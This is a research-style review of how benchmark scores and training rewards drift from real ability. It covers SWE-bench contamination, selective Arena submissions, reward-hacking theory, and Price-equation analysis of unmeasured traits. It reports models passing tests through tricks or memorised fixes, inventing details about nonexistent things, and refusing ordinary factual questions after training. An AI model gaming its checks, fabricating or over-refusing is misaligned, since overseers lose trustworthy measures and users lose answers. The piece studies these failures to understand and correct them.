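SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of a public score that stopped tracking ability. Before giving up the benchmark in February 2026, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least 59.4% of those tasks had seriously flawed tests or descriptions. In one, the tests require a function named get_annotation, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails.

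Models pass some of these tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description left out, and the model wrote in its reasoning, from memory, roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

The published totals give an idea of how often this happens. OpenAI's 59.4% amounts to 82 flawed tasks, about 16% of the benchmark. *Vibe Coding* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5's score as 95.0%, so the model failed 25 of the 500 tasks. It must have passed at least 57 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers thought extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. A strong model could work out some of the missing details from a project's conventions, but 57 tasks is a lot to pass that way.

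It is harder to tell whether the pursuit of rank caused this. The official fixes are public code, and a company that trains on large amounts of public code will pick them up without trying. In the 1991 model, an accidental leak is noise in the measure, unrelated to effort. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites evidence that models reproduce SWE-bench fixes far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark, which counts against the simplest accidental explanation. But people copy and discuss benchmark tasks much more than ordinary code, so these fixes would turn up more often in any large collection of web pages.

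OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its checks found fewer and milder cases of recall, and no model could write out a complete fix word for word. On the 731 public tasks, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, saying in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that it did so because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, not because of contamination. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a repaired version with 642 tasks, which took 23 engineers 404 hours to check. The leading models already score near the maximum on it.

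*Vibe Coding* treats the gap between a model's scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro as a measure of inflation. Claude Fable 5 drops from 95.0% on Verified to 80.0% on Pro, and Claude Opus 4.8 drops from 88.6% to 69.2%. But the gap does not measure inflation alone, because SWE-Bench Pro's designers meant its tasks to be longer and more realistic, and some of its broken tasks reject correct work.

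Faulty benchmark items can make models look much weaker than they are. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts found wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in all six physics benchmarks they audited. On the corrected benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Sol solved more than 90% of the problems within four attempts. A gap between an old benchmark and a new one is therefore weak evidence about training until someone has checked that both are graded correctly and about equally hard.

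A cleaner method is to split one benchmark into a public half and a private half. *GIM* (2026) did this with a new set of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two halves correlated at about 0.97, and no model did unusually well on the public half. This is evidence against the idea that publishing tasks immediately inflates scores. But the benchmark was new, so laboratories had had little time or reason to train for it. Repeating the comparison after laboratories had competed on the public half for a year or two would test the prediction better. *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, which keeps 76 of its 100 coding tasks private, would allow the same test.

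### Testing in private and publishing the best result

A laboratory can also rise in a ranking without changing how it trains its models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena) let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period the paper covers.

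If a company submits ten equally good versions whose ratings differ only by chance, the highest rating will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. If the versions do differ, the company can also pick the one that suits the site's voters best. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by roughly 100 points, a lead that corresponds to winning about 64% of votes on the Arena. The researchers then submitted their own private versions to the real site and found that a company could gain in the rankings even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

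The inflation comes from choosing a version after seeing the ratings. Fresh tasks don't prevent this, since visitors to the Arena already bring their own prompts, but a new round of votes on the chosen version would remove the part due to luck. The practice takes little away from unmeasured abilities, apart from the resources spent on extra versions, so it is less like the usual multitask problem than the case George Baker analysed, in which an action raises the measure and adds nothing of value.

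Companies can select results across benchmarks too. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. They also criticise OpenAI for secretly funding FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, with only a verbal agreement not to train on it. The arrangement is a reason for distrust, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement.

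### A comparison that found little difference

Most of the evidence so far comes from a few benchmarks and models that had already attracted suspicion. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for gaming much more broadly and found little. Their method puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, using the formula

score = σ(α·(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores respond to the difference between them. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The main fit covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

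To test for gaming, Ho and colleagues estimated the models' capabilities twice, once from nine benchmarks that laboratories "optimized for" and once from ten others. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so that the two groups would be similarly difficult, and put one benchmark in both groups to link the scales. They repeated this with different linking benchmarks and averaged the results. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals less than three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences about as large, with p-values from 0.1 to 0.37 depending on the linking benchmark.

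This result deserves weight because it draws on many laboratories and many kinds of task. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that some companies, but not others, inflate their apparent progress by a year on the benchmarks they advertise. It also agrees with the GSM1k result for the strongest models. But the test could have missed several things.

One problem is that a benchmark counts as optimised for if any of eight companies has ever publicly reported a score on it. A company may report a score without having trained for the benchmark, or train for it without reporting the result. Mistakes in either direction shrink the measured difference. The dataset also leaves out models and agent systems that are heavily optimised for one benchmark, such as the many built for SWE-bench Verified. This makes sense for tracking general progress, but it removes some of the systems most likely to show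 the predicted effect.

A more serious weakness comes from the formula. Suppose special training raises every model's capability by δ on one benchmark. The score becomes σ(α·(C + δ − D)), which is the same score the models would get without special training if the benchmark's difficulty were D − δ. The fit will therefore give the benchmark a lower difficulty and leave the capability estimates unchanged. The linking benchmark doesn't prevent this, because it fixes the models' positions but not the difficulties of the other benchmarks. Even a boost that grows in proportion to capability can be absorbed by α. The test is mainly sensitive to uneven boosts, where some models do better on the advertised benchmarks than others of similar general ability, and averaging over all the models hides much of that unevenness. If the big laboratories face the same rankings and respond similarly, as the multitask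 model suggests they would, the test should find little evidence of special training.

Training for an advertised benchmark may also improve results on the others, just as bonuses for maths and language results in India also improved science results. The 0.12 would then be the difference between two gains, and could be small even if laboratories worked very hard on the advertised benchmarks. This would be better than mere inflation, but it would look the same in this test as no special training.

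### How few tasks a developer has to train on

The return on training for a benchmark depends on how the ranking combines task scores. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, worked out the smallest number of tasks a developer must train on to put a given model first. When the ranking uses the average score, the developer needs the fewest tasks by starting with those where the model has the most to gain and continuing until the total gain covers the gap to the leader.

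A model that trails the leader by an average of 5 points across 57 subjects is 285 points behind in total. If it scores 40% on each of its five weakest subjects, perfect scores on those five would add 300 points and put it first.

Gordienko and colleagues ran the calculation on published results for 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and for 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the median number of tasks required.

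| How the ranking combines tasks | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority: the winner must match or beat each rival on at least half the tasks | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate: the share of models that a model matches or beats, averaged over tasks | 44.5 | 22 |

When models are ranked by average score, a typical model needs training on just over a quarter of MMLU to reach first place. Competitive models need less, and 14% of models could get there with five subjects or fewer. On BIG-Bench Hard, where thousands of models compete, only about 1% could do so with five tasks.

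Mean win rate is the hardest rule to exploit, because a model gains nothing more on a task once it has beaten every other model there. To move up, the developer has to improve the model on many tasks. But a model's win rate also depends on which rivals are in the comparison. This was one reason HELM, the evaluation project that supplied the MMLU results, used average scores for a new ranking in 2025.

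The calculation favors the developer by assuming that training on a task produces a perfect score and never lowers the score on any other task. Real training often achieves less, so the true numbers are probably higher. The second assumption also rules out the cross-effect that Holmström and Milgrom's model is about. The study therefore gives an idea of how tempting narrow training might be, but it can't show how often laboratories do it or how much it weakens their models' other abilities.

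### Whether competition makes laboratories alike

Raman and colleagues show that developers chasing the same ranking need not end up with much the same model. In their analysis, each developer divides its investment between several abilities, weighing its chance of beating its rivals against the cost of the investment. Developers that are equally good at producing each ability can settle on identical plans, while those with different strengths may specialise.

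In one of their examples, two developers compete on two equally weighted abilities. Each gets four times as much from investing in its stronger ability as from the same investment in its weaker one. Under the example's cost assumptions, there is a stable outcome in which each developer invests only in its strength, even though the same ranking applies to both. A laboratory can thus neglect an ability that the ranking measures, because effort on another ability earns it more.

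The data show laboratories drawing closer in performance without becoming interchangeable. Raman and colleagues followed eight categories of LM Arena, including coding, mathematics and creative writing, from March 2024 to September 2026. A developer's new model tended to improve most in the categories where the developer had been furthest behind. Each extra 10 points of deficit in a category was associated with 4.8 more points of improvement. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leading model and the fiftieth shrank by 66%.

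In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the developer's models were either better in every quarter or worse in every quarter than expected from the developer's overall strength and the category's difficulty. Cohere's models, for example, were always relatively good at creative writing. Ho and colleagues found something similar on fixed benchmarks. Claude models did better than their general capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

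Laboratories may have caught up because they directed effort at their measured weaknesses. Weak areas may also have been easier to improve, or methods may have spread between companies, and Raman and colleagues don't claim that rankings caused the catching up. Every category in their data has a public score, so the data can't show whether laboratories sacrificed abilities that nobody ranks to make these gains.

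## Checking the model's assumptions against gradient training

Laboratories choose how to spend their resources, so the economic argument applies to them with little adjustment. Some researchers think it applies just as well to a model in training, and that an incomplete measure will always draw an AI system away from whatever isn't measured.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gave an early formal version. A person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. In the paper's example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its designers ask only for the first two. A resource constraint limits how high the attributes can go together. If the robot's optimisation converges, it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum.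 A second theorem gives conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls below any given level. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it infeasible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to matter. The robot has no private cost of effort. The trade-off comes from the resource constraint, because once resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another.

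### Wang and Huang's theorem

Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang made the strongest claim of this kind in March 2026. Their *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* presents reward hacking as inevitable for any optimised AI system, whatever the training method. They start from axioms that they think no alignment researcher could deny. The quality of a system's work has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The system's behaviour responds to the evaluation, and the system has a fixed budget B of effort to divide among the dimensions. (A fifth axiom, about tools, comes in later.)

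The quality of each dimension depends only on the effort that goes into it, with diminishing returns. The principal gives dimension i a true weight wᵢ. The system behaves as if it gave each dimension this effective weight instead:

- measured dimensions: λ·rᵢ + (1 − λ)·wᵢ
- unmeasured dimensions: (1 − λ)·wᵢ

Here rᵢ is the weight the evaluation puts on the dimension, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the principal's real aims, drives behaviour.

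By Proposition 1, the system gives every unmeasured dimension less effort than the ideal division of the same budget would, or at most the same amount. The ratio of effective to true weight is 1 − λ for every unmeasured dimension and higher for every measured one. With the lowest ratio, an unmeasured dimension could gain effort over the ideal only if every other dimension that had effort in the ideal division gained too, and the total would then exceed the budget.

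The argument works if the ideal division gives some effort to both kinds of dimension. If it gives none to the unmeasured ones, the system may lose nothing, which the proposition wrongly rules out. A larger problem is that the premises already assume that the dimensions compete for effort. With a fixed budget and separate production for each dimension, extra effort on one has to come from another and can't also benefit the others. Holmström and Milgrom left the sign of C₁₂ open, whereas Wang and Huang in effect assume substitutes. They concede that effort on a measured dimension can benefit a related unmeasured one, but say that this only weakens the distortion. However, bonuses for maths and language in India raised science results too, so the size of such benefits can determine whether an unmeasured ability improves or declines.

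The theorem defines under-investment relative to an ideal, which also limits what it can predict. A model could improve on every dimension during training, with no crowding out, and still fall short of the best use of the same budget.

### The distortion index and the effect of more tools

Wang and Huang call the ratio of effective to true weight the distortion index. They propose calculating it before deployment, because developers can often differentiate a reward model (a network that scores responses) to find out what it rewards. Under Corollary 1, which assumes the same production function for every dimension, a measured dimension gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1.

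This is false, as an example with three dimensions shows. Each dimension has a true weight of 1 and a quality of ln(1 + e), where e is the effort spent on it. The total effort budget is 9 and λ is 0.5. The evaluation puts weights of 1.2 and 5 on the first two dimensions and ignores the third. The system allocates its effort so that the effective weight divided by 1 + e is the same for every dimension. The three values of 1 + e are therefore in the ratio 1.1 : 3 : 0.5 and add up to 12.

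| Dimension | Evaluation weight | Distortion index | Effort | Ideal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.87 | 3 |
| Second | 5 | 3.0 | 6.83 | 3 |
| Third | none | 0.5 | 0.30 | 3 |

The first dimension has an index above 1 but gets too little effort, because the second takes so much. The threshold in this example is the average index, 1.53, rather than 1. A dimension with an index below 1 can also get too much effort: with evaluation weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first dimension has an index of 0.9 and gets 4.4 units.

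The corollary's ranking of dimensions holds only if their true weights are equal, a condition the corollary doesn't state. With λ at 0.5, an unmeasured dimension worth 4 has an effective weight of 2, while a measured dimension worth 1, with an evaluation weight of 2, has an effective weight of 1.5. The unmeasured dimension gets more effort even though its index is lower (0.5 versus 1.5). A developer therefore can't tell from a single dimension's index whether a model will put too much effort into that dimension.

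Proposition 2 is about systems with many tools. Under the fifth axiom, each tool adds a dimension of quality, as do some fixed fraction of the pairs of tools, so the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. It follows from the axioms that if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of dimensions, the measured share of quality shrinks toward zero.

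Wang and Huang then conclude that the distortion must eventually exceed that of any system with better coverage. They cite Proposition 1 for the claim that distortion rises as coverage falls, but it doesn't prove that. In the example above, the ideal total quality is 4.16 and the system falls short by 0.78. If the evaluation stops rewarding the second dimension, coverage drops from two thirds to one third, but the shortfall also drops, to 0.22. If it rewards nothing, the effective weights are proportional to the true ones and the shortfall disappears.

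The loss also doesn't have to grow without limit, although the paper's abstract says it does. Suppose the evaluation covers one dimension, with a weight of 1, while the number of dimensions keeps increasing. With the same budget and production function, the loss levels off at about 0.31 and the ideal total at 9. More tools could still make hacking worse in practice. Wang and Huang suggest a good test of this, which is to give the same base model increasingly large sets of tools and measure its quality on dimensions the evaluation doesn't cover.

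### Behaving as if it had an objective

Wang and Huang model an AI system as if it maximises an objective, without claiming that it literally does. They follow a common position in economics, that a model needs only to predict behaviour. They also propose a check from consumer theory. If a system picks one mix of qualities when it could have had another, it shouldn't pick the second when the first would have taken fewer resources. Choices that pass this test are consistent with some objective.

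Passing would be weak support for the theorem, because the objective could be quite different from the one with weights λ and 1 − λ. Behaviour can also depend on more than the reward and the principal's aims. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses a simple learner that earns full reward by always picking the right subtask, but also earns a reward half the time by consistently picking the wrong one. Training strengthens the right choice if the learner starts with a high enough chance of making it, but the same reward can strengthen the wrong choice if that chance is too low. An objective has to include the model's starting point to explain both outcomes. The KL-penalised objective includes it through the reference policy, but Wang and Huang's doesn't. Fitting a different λ to each trained model would describe the results without predicting them.

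Training on a score can still crowd out what the score doesn't measure, as the economic model predicts. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models from the Qwen and Llama families against two reward models, one built on each family. Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen one gave higher scores to confident detail, and the Llama one to displays of diligence. The researchers then asked the models about 300 studies, towns and other things that don't exist. Models trained on the Qwen scores invented details 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 83% and 95% before this training. Those trained on the Llama scores did so only 17% and 30% of the time, but they had largely stopped answering ordinary factual questions, leaving 67% and 98% unanswered and often explaining how to look the answer up.

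The models' behaviour changed with the reward much as an economist would expect. Correct answers, which neither reward model measured, became rarer, falling from 35% to 2% in one combination. Most of that decline came from models not answering, so it doesn't show that they had forgotten the facts. Overall quality, as measured by two stronger reward models, rose and then levelled off, but 41% to 66% of the gain in the training score had no matching gain in quality. The reward models neither penalised nor favoured agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, and the trained models became no more likely to do it.

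### Who chooses

The agent in the 1991 model knows the pay rule and chooses its efforts once. Gradient training makes many small changes to a language model, using only the attempts it happened to produce. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that a simplified version of this process follows much the same equation that biologists use for natural selection. A kind of response becomes more common if it scores above the current average and rarer if it scores below. Among equally correct kinds, the one most common at the start eventually takes over.

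The prediction then depends on the language model's starting habits as well as on the reward. Training can change an unmeasured quality even if that quality takes no effort to produce. For example, if the coding attempts that pass happen to be badly commented, the model can learn to comment badly.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes an extreme case. The researchers trained a small mathematics model on a single geometry problem, for which it could get the reward by writing the correct answer, 40, without any reasoning. Over 58 training steps, the average response shrank from 511 tokens (pieces of words) to 46, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 65% to 48%. The reward did not penalize long answers, so the model gained nothing by cutting its reasoning. Training reinforced a shortcut that happened to produce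 the right answer, and the model carried it over to other problems.

### What the learner might be spending

A teacher has a limited number of hours, but it isn't obvious what the equivalent limit is for a model in training. The probabilities of all the responses to a prompt do have a fixed total of one, so making one response more likely makes others less likely. This fits the models that stopped answering factual questions, because explanations of how to look something up took the place of answers. But the constraint applies only within a single prompt, so it doesn't make a request to fix a bug compete with a question about geography.

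It is also hard to find a counterpart to the teacher's private cost in gradient training. Practising mathematics doesn't tire a model and make it harder to practise writing. The KL penalty is a little like a cost, and it is zero at the reference policy, much as the contractor's marginal cost is zero at h hours. But the laboratory sets the penalty and knows its exact size, so it isn't private.

The penalty is also an average over prompts. If training could set the response probabilities for each prompt separately, the penalty for changing one prompt's responses wouldn't depend on changes to another's. C₁₂ would then be zero for abilities that appear on different prompts, and equation 7 would predict no crowding out. In a real network, the prompts share parameters, so training on one can change the responses to another. The penalty doesn't determine whether these changes help or harm. Some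 runs also set its weight to zero, including the main experiments of *ExTra* (2026), which studies ways to make models explore more varied solutions.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found little sign that each new skill uses up part of a limited budget of shared parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, they raised a 7.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training just 13 numbers, and to 95% by training 120. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that an add-on with under 0.5% as many parameters as the model could reproduce the accuracy gains of reinforcement learning in four pairs of models.

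Morris and colleagues suspect that the Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would make this skill unusually easy to bring out. Their result still undermines the idea that a model must give up one ability to make room for another, but it doesn't show that small updates have small side effects. Each of the 13 numbers adjusts many of the network's weights at once, so changing one could alter responses to unrelated prompts.

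Training steps are scarce too, but they belong to the laboratory's budget, because the people who plan the run decide how to divide them.

Response length is the closest thing a language model has to a budget of its own. *ExTra* caps responses at 4,096 tokens during training, and a model that fills that space with calculations has no room to explain them. Below the cap, though, responses can grow. In one set of runs by Wang, Du and colleagues, the average length rose from 218 to 847 tokens, so the model could add material without removing any.

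A designer can also impose a budget when using a finished model. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, analyse systems in which each copy of a model gets a computing limit and a prompt describing what to aim for. It is reasonable here to assume that qualities compete for a fixed total. In their analysis, a larger budget increases output but doesn't expand the range of mixes that a designer can obtain from one copy. Crowding out is therefore plausible within an answer when space or computing is tight, but this doesn't establish that training on one task reduces ability on another.

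### Whether the learner knows the pay rule

A teacher who knows which topics are on the exam can plan lessons around them. An ordinary training run doesn't include the scoring rule in the model's input, and a score can have an effect only after the model has produced a response.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested what happens when the scoring rule has gaps by training a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python exercises from a benchmark called MBPP. One version used the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other used about a hundred automatically generated ones. The original tests inflated the training score by 8.4 points by accepting programs that failed the larger set. About half of these programs were wrong, and the rest failed only because of quirks in the tests.

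A worker who knew about the gaps in the tests could have aimed for them. But the language model's share of wrong programs that passed the weaker tests stayed level over 400 training steps, and it had already written the same wrong programs before training. On new exercises, the version trained with the weaker tests scored only 0.2 points lower than the one trained with the stronger tests, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. Two other small models gave similar results. The weaker tests had mostly rewarded mistakes the models already made and had not taught them to find more.

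Longer runs or larger models could give different results. A model that can work out how its grader operates, and adjusts its behaviour accordingly, is much more like Holmström and Milgrom's teacher.

### Whether noise calls for weaker rewards

In equation 7, noise in a measure is a reason to tie less pay to it, because the agent dislikes risk. Standard training is not risk-averse. As *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the usual objective is the average reward, so two policies with the same average are equally good however much their rewards vary.

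Noise has a different effect in training than in Holmström and Milgrom's model. Rad and colleagues describe a pass-or-fail grader by J, the share of correct responses it accepts minus the share of wrong responses it accepts. A grader that passes 90% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6. In Rad and colleagues' model, correct responses eventually take over whenever J is above zero, and wrong ones take over when it is below zero. Experiments with artificial noise on Python tasks showed the same reversal at zero.

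Noise slows training. Doubling the length of a long run cuts the remaining share of wrong responses to about a quarter if the grader is perfect, but only halves it if the grader sometimes rejects correct responses. So random noise is a reason to train longer or collect more scores, and the risk term in equation 7 drops out.

This applies only to errors that average out. A weak test that accepts the same wrong program every time will keep rewarding it, however many attempts the laboratory collects. In the economic model, such a test is a measure poorly aligned with the goal, which is closer to George Baker's case than to noise.

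Developers can build in something like risk aversion. *RVPO* (2026) penalises responses whose scores vary widely across objectives. This discourages a model from neglecting one scored objective in favour of another, but it can't protect a quality that has no score.

None of this disposes of the multitask problem, which Holmström and Milgrom could derive without risk aversion.

### A constant reward is different from a flat wage

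A worker on a flat wage still works, as the contractor does for h hours without a bonus. But a model that gets a constant reward learns nothing new from it and keeps the ability it already had.

When every attempt in a group gets the same score, the common method of comparing attempts within the group produces no update from the scores. *ExTra* includes a short proof. If the run has a KL penalty, the update comes only from that penalty.

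The full objective leads to the same place. For a reward and a KL penalty with weight γ, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(reward/γ)

A constant reward multiplies every response's probability by the same factor. That factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one, which leaves the reference policy. Raising the constant from 1 to 100 therefore doesn't change the policy, whereas a much higher flat wage might attract a different worker.

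*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tried this on 190 mathematics problems. The model had solved each problem in either all or none of 512 attempts, so its attempts almost always received equal scores. The learning signal vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

A constant reward is harmless under the common method, which subtracts the average reward. Without that subtraction, the updates still average out to zero, but chance differences in which responses the model samples can move the parameters. Random rewards, which are also uninformative, can have a larger effect. Zhang cites a 2025 finding that they produced large gains on MATH-500 because of a bias in how the algorithm limits its updates.

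Creative thinking needs teaching time every year, so pupils lose out straight away if their teacher moves all those hours to the exam. A model's ability, by contrast, is stored in its parameters and stays there when a training run ignores it. Training reduces that ability only if the updates disturb those parameters or make the model less likely to use the ability.

The economists' advice about flat wages therefore applies only partly to model training. Workers on a flat wage still do useful unmeasured work, whereas giving a model a constant reward amounts to skipping this stage of training, which preserves what pretraining produced and adds nothing. A laboratory that wants better coding still has to reward some responses more than others and decide how large the difference should be.

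### Learning only from responses that already occur

A worker can respond to a new bonus by trying something for the first time, but reinforcement learning can reward a response only after the model has produced it. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, a kind of response that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Real language models give almost every response some tiny probability, so the practical limit is whether a good one appears among the samples.

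Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, show that learning can stall completely. They tried to train a small model to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each. The model never found one, so every attempt scored zero and its parameters didn't change. Three methods designed for sparse rewards also failed.

The model learned to solve the hard puzzles once the training mix included an equal number of easier ones, with five branches of five points each. But when the easier puzzles had only two branches, the model often learned to explore two branches and give up, which was useless on the hard ones.

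The boundary can therefore move during training. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), the chance of solving a long problem falls exponentially with the number of steps, so making each step more reliable can make a previously hopeless problem solvable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gets past the boundary more directly, by giving the model small hints from a teacher until some attempts succeed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review of this research, notes that results vary with the base model, the task and the length of training. The claim that reinforcement learning can only bring out what a model could already do is too strong.

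The same limit applies to exploits. If a coding model never tries to alter the tests, training can't reward it for doing so, however much the exploit would raise its score. But a single success can be enough for training to start reinforcing an exploit. When only one attempt in a group of eight passes, it gets a weight of +2.65 in the update, about twice what each pass gets when three succeed, whether it solved the problem or bypassed it.

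## Predicting the shift when the learner does not choose

In the 1991 model, the bonus affects unmeasured work through the teacher's choices, and C₁₂ determines whether more test preparation means less of everything else. A language model in ordinary training makes no such choices. Its unmeasured behavior shifts because the responses that training makes more likely have other properties besides a high score.

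Animal breeders know that selecting for one trait can change others. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) compares these side effects with what happens in reinforcement learning. It shows that an equation George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution also describes how a language model's habits change in training.

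### The Price equation

Let p and p′ be the probabilities of a given prompt and response before and after an update. The ratio w = p′/p is the response's growth factor, so a response with w = 1.2 has become 20% more likely. Each response also has a trait score s. If the trait is commenting, s could be 1 for a commented patch and 0 for an uncommented one. The trait's level T is the average of s over the responses the model gives.

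Weighting each old response by w gives the average after the update. If s′ is a response's trait score after the update, and E stands for an average over the old responses, the change in the trait's level is

ΔT = E[w·s′] − E[s]

Adding and subtracting E[w·s] turns this into

ΔT = (E[w·s] − E[s]) + E[w·(s′ − s)]

The average of w is exactly 1, because the new probabilities add up to one. (This requires that the update gives no probability to a response that had none before.) The part in brackets is therefore the covariance of w and s, which leaves the Price equation:

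ΔT = Cov(w, s) + E[w·(s′ − s)]

The covariance is the selection term. Suppose half of a model's patches have comments. If an update makes those patches 10% more likely and the rest 10% less likely, the covariance is 0.05 and the share of commented patches rises from 50% to 55%.

The other part, the transmission term, covers changes in the trait scores of given responses. It is zero for any trait measured from the text alone, since a patch without comments has none whichever version of the model wrote it. It may not be zero for a trait measured inside the network, because an update can change how the network represents the same text.

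This derivation doesn't depend on how the learner works, so the equation would hold even if someone had edited the model's parameters by hand. But w is known only after the update, so a forecast requires a substitute that is available beforehand, and the obvious candidate is the reward.

### What a KL penalty implies

With a KL penalty, one can work out exactly how the reward determines w, at least for a policy that is free to take any shape. Let π be the policy on one prompt, π₀ the reference policy, r the reward and γ the weight of the penalty. The best policy maximizes

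E[r] − γ·KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average is over responses from π. The answer has the form already used for a constant reward:

π* = π₀ · exp(r/γ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r = γ·log(π*/π₀) + γ·log Z. Putting this in place of r in the objective turns it into

γ·log Z − γ·KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy π affects only the KL part, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy.

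If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the incentive strength is 1/γ. Now let s be some unmeasured quality, such as whether a maintainer would accept the code. As 1/γ increases, each response's weight, π₀·exp(r/γ), grows at the rate r, while Z grows at the average rate E[r]. The average quality therefore changes at the rate

E[r·s] − E[r]·E[s] = Cov(r, s)

with all averages under the best policy at the current strength. This is the selection term again. A small increase in 1/γ gives each response a growth factor of 1 + (r − E[r]) times the increase, so the covariance of w and s is the covariance of r and s times the increase.

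By the same argument, the average reward rises at a rate equal to its own variance. Dividing one rate by the other gives the change in unmeasured quality for each unit gained in average reward:

Cov(r, s) / Var(r)

This ratio is the counterpart of −C₁₂/C₂₂ in equation 7, which gives the change in unmeasured effort for each extra unit of measured effort. A negative covariance between reward and quality corresponds to the two kinds of effort being substitutes, and a positive covariance to their being complements.

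C₁₂ depends on what the teacher finds burdensome, which a school board can't easily find out. The covariance, however, depends on the grader and on the responses the model already gives. A developer can estimate it before training by sampling responses, grading them, and having people judge the quality that the grader leaves out.

### Two models with the same scores

Two coding models each pass their tests 40% of the time, and each writes sound code, meaning code a maintainer would accept, 70% of the time. Some sound code fails, for example because the tests require a function name that the task description never gave, and some code passes through tricks that don't fix the problem. The models differ only in how strongly soundness and passing are correlated.

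| Kind of response | Reward | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and passing | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Trick and passing | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sound but failing | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Poor and failing | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In case A the covariance of reward and soundness is 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.02. In case B it is 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.7 = −0.08.

At 1/γ = 1, the formula multiplies the weight of every passing response by 2.72. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one leaves each passing response 1.61 times as likely as before and each failing one 0.59 times as likely. Soundness in case A becomes 0.3 × 1.61 + 0.4 × 0.59, or 0.72. The same calculation gives the other entries.

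| Incentive strength (1/γ) | Pass rate, both cases | Soundness, case A | Soundness, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The same reward at the same strength makes one model's code slightly better and the other's much worse. The pass rate and the KL distance from the reference policy would be identical in both runs, so a developer tracking them couldn't tell which model's code was getting worse.

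With a pass-or-fail grader, training moves average quality toward that of the passing responses. In case A, 75% of passes and 67% of failures are sound. In case B, 50% of passes and 83% of failures are sound. This kind of optimum changes how many responses pass but not the share of passes that are sound, so however strong the reward, soundness can't rise above 75% in case A or fall below 50% in case B.

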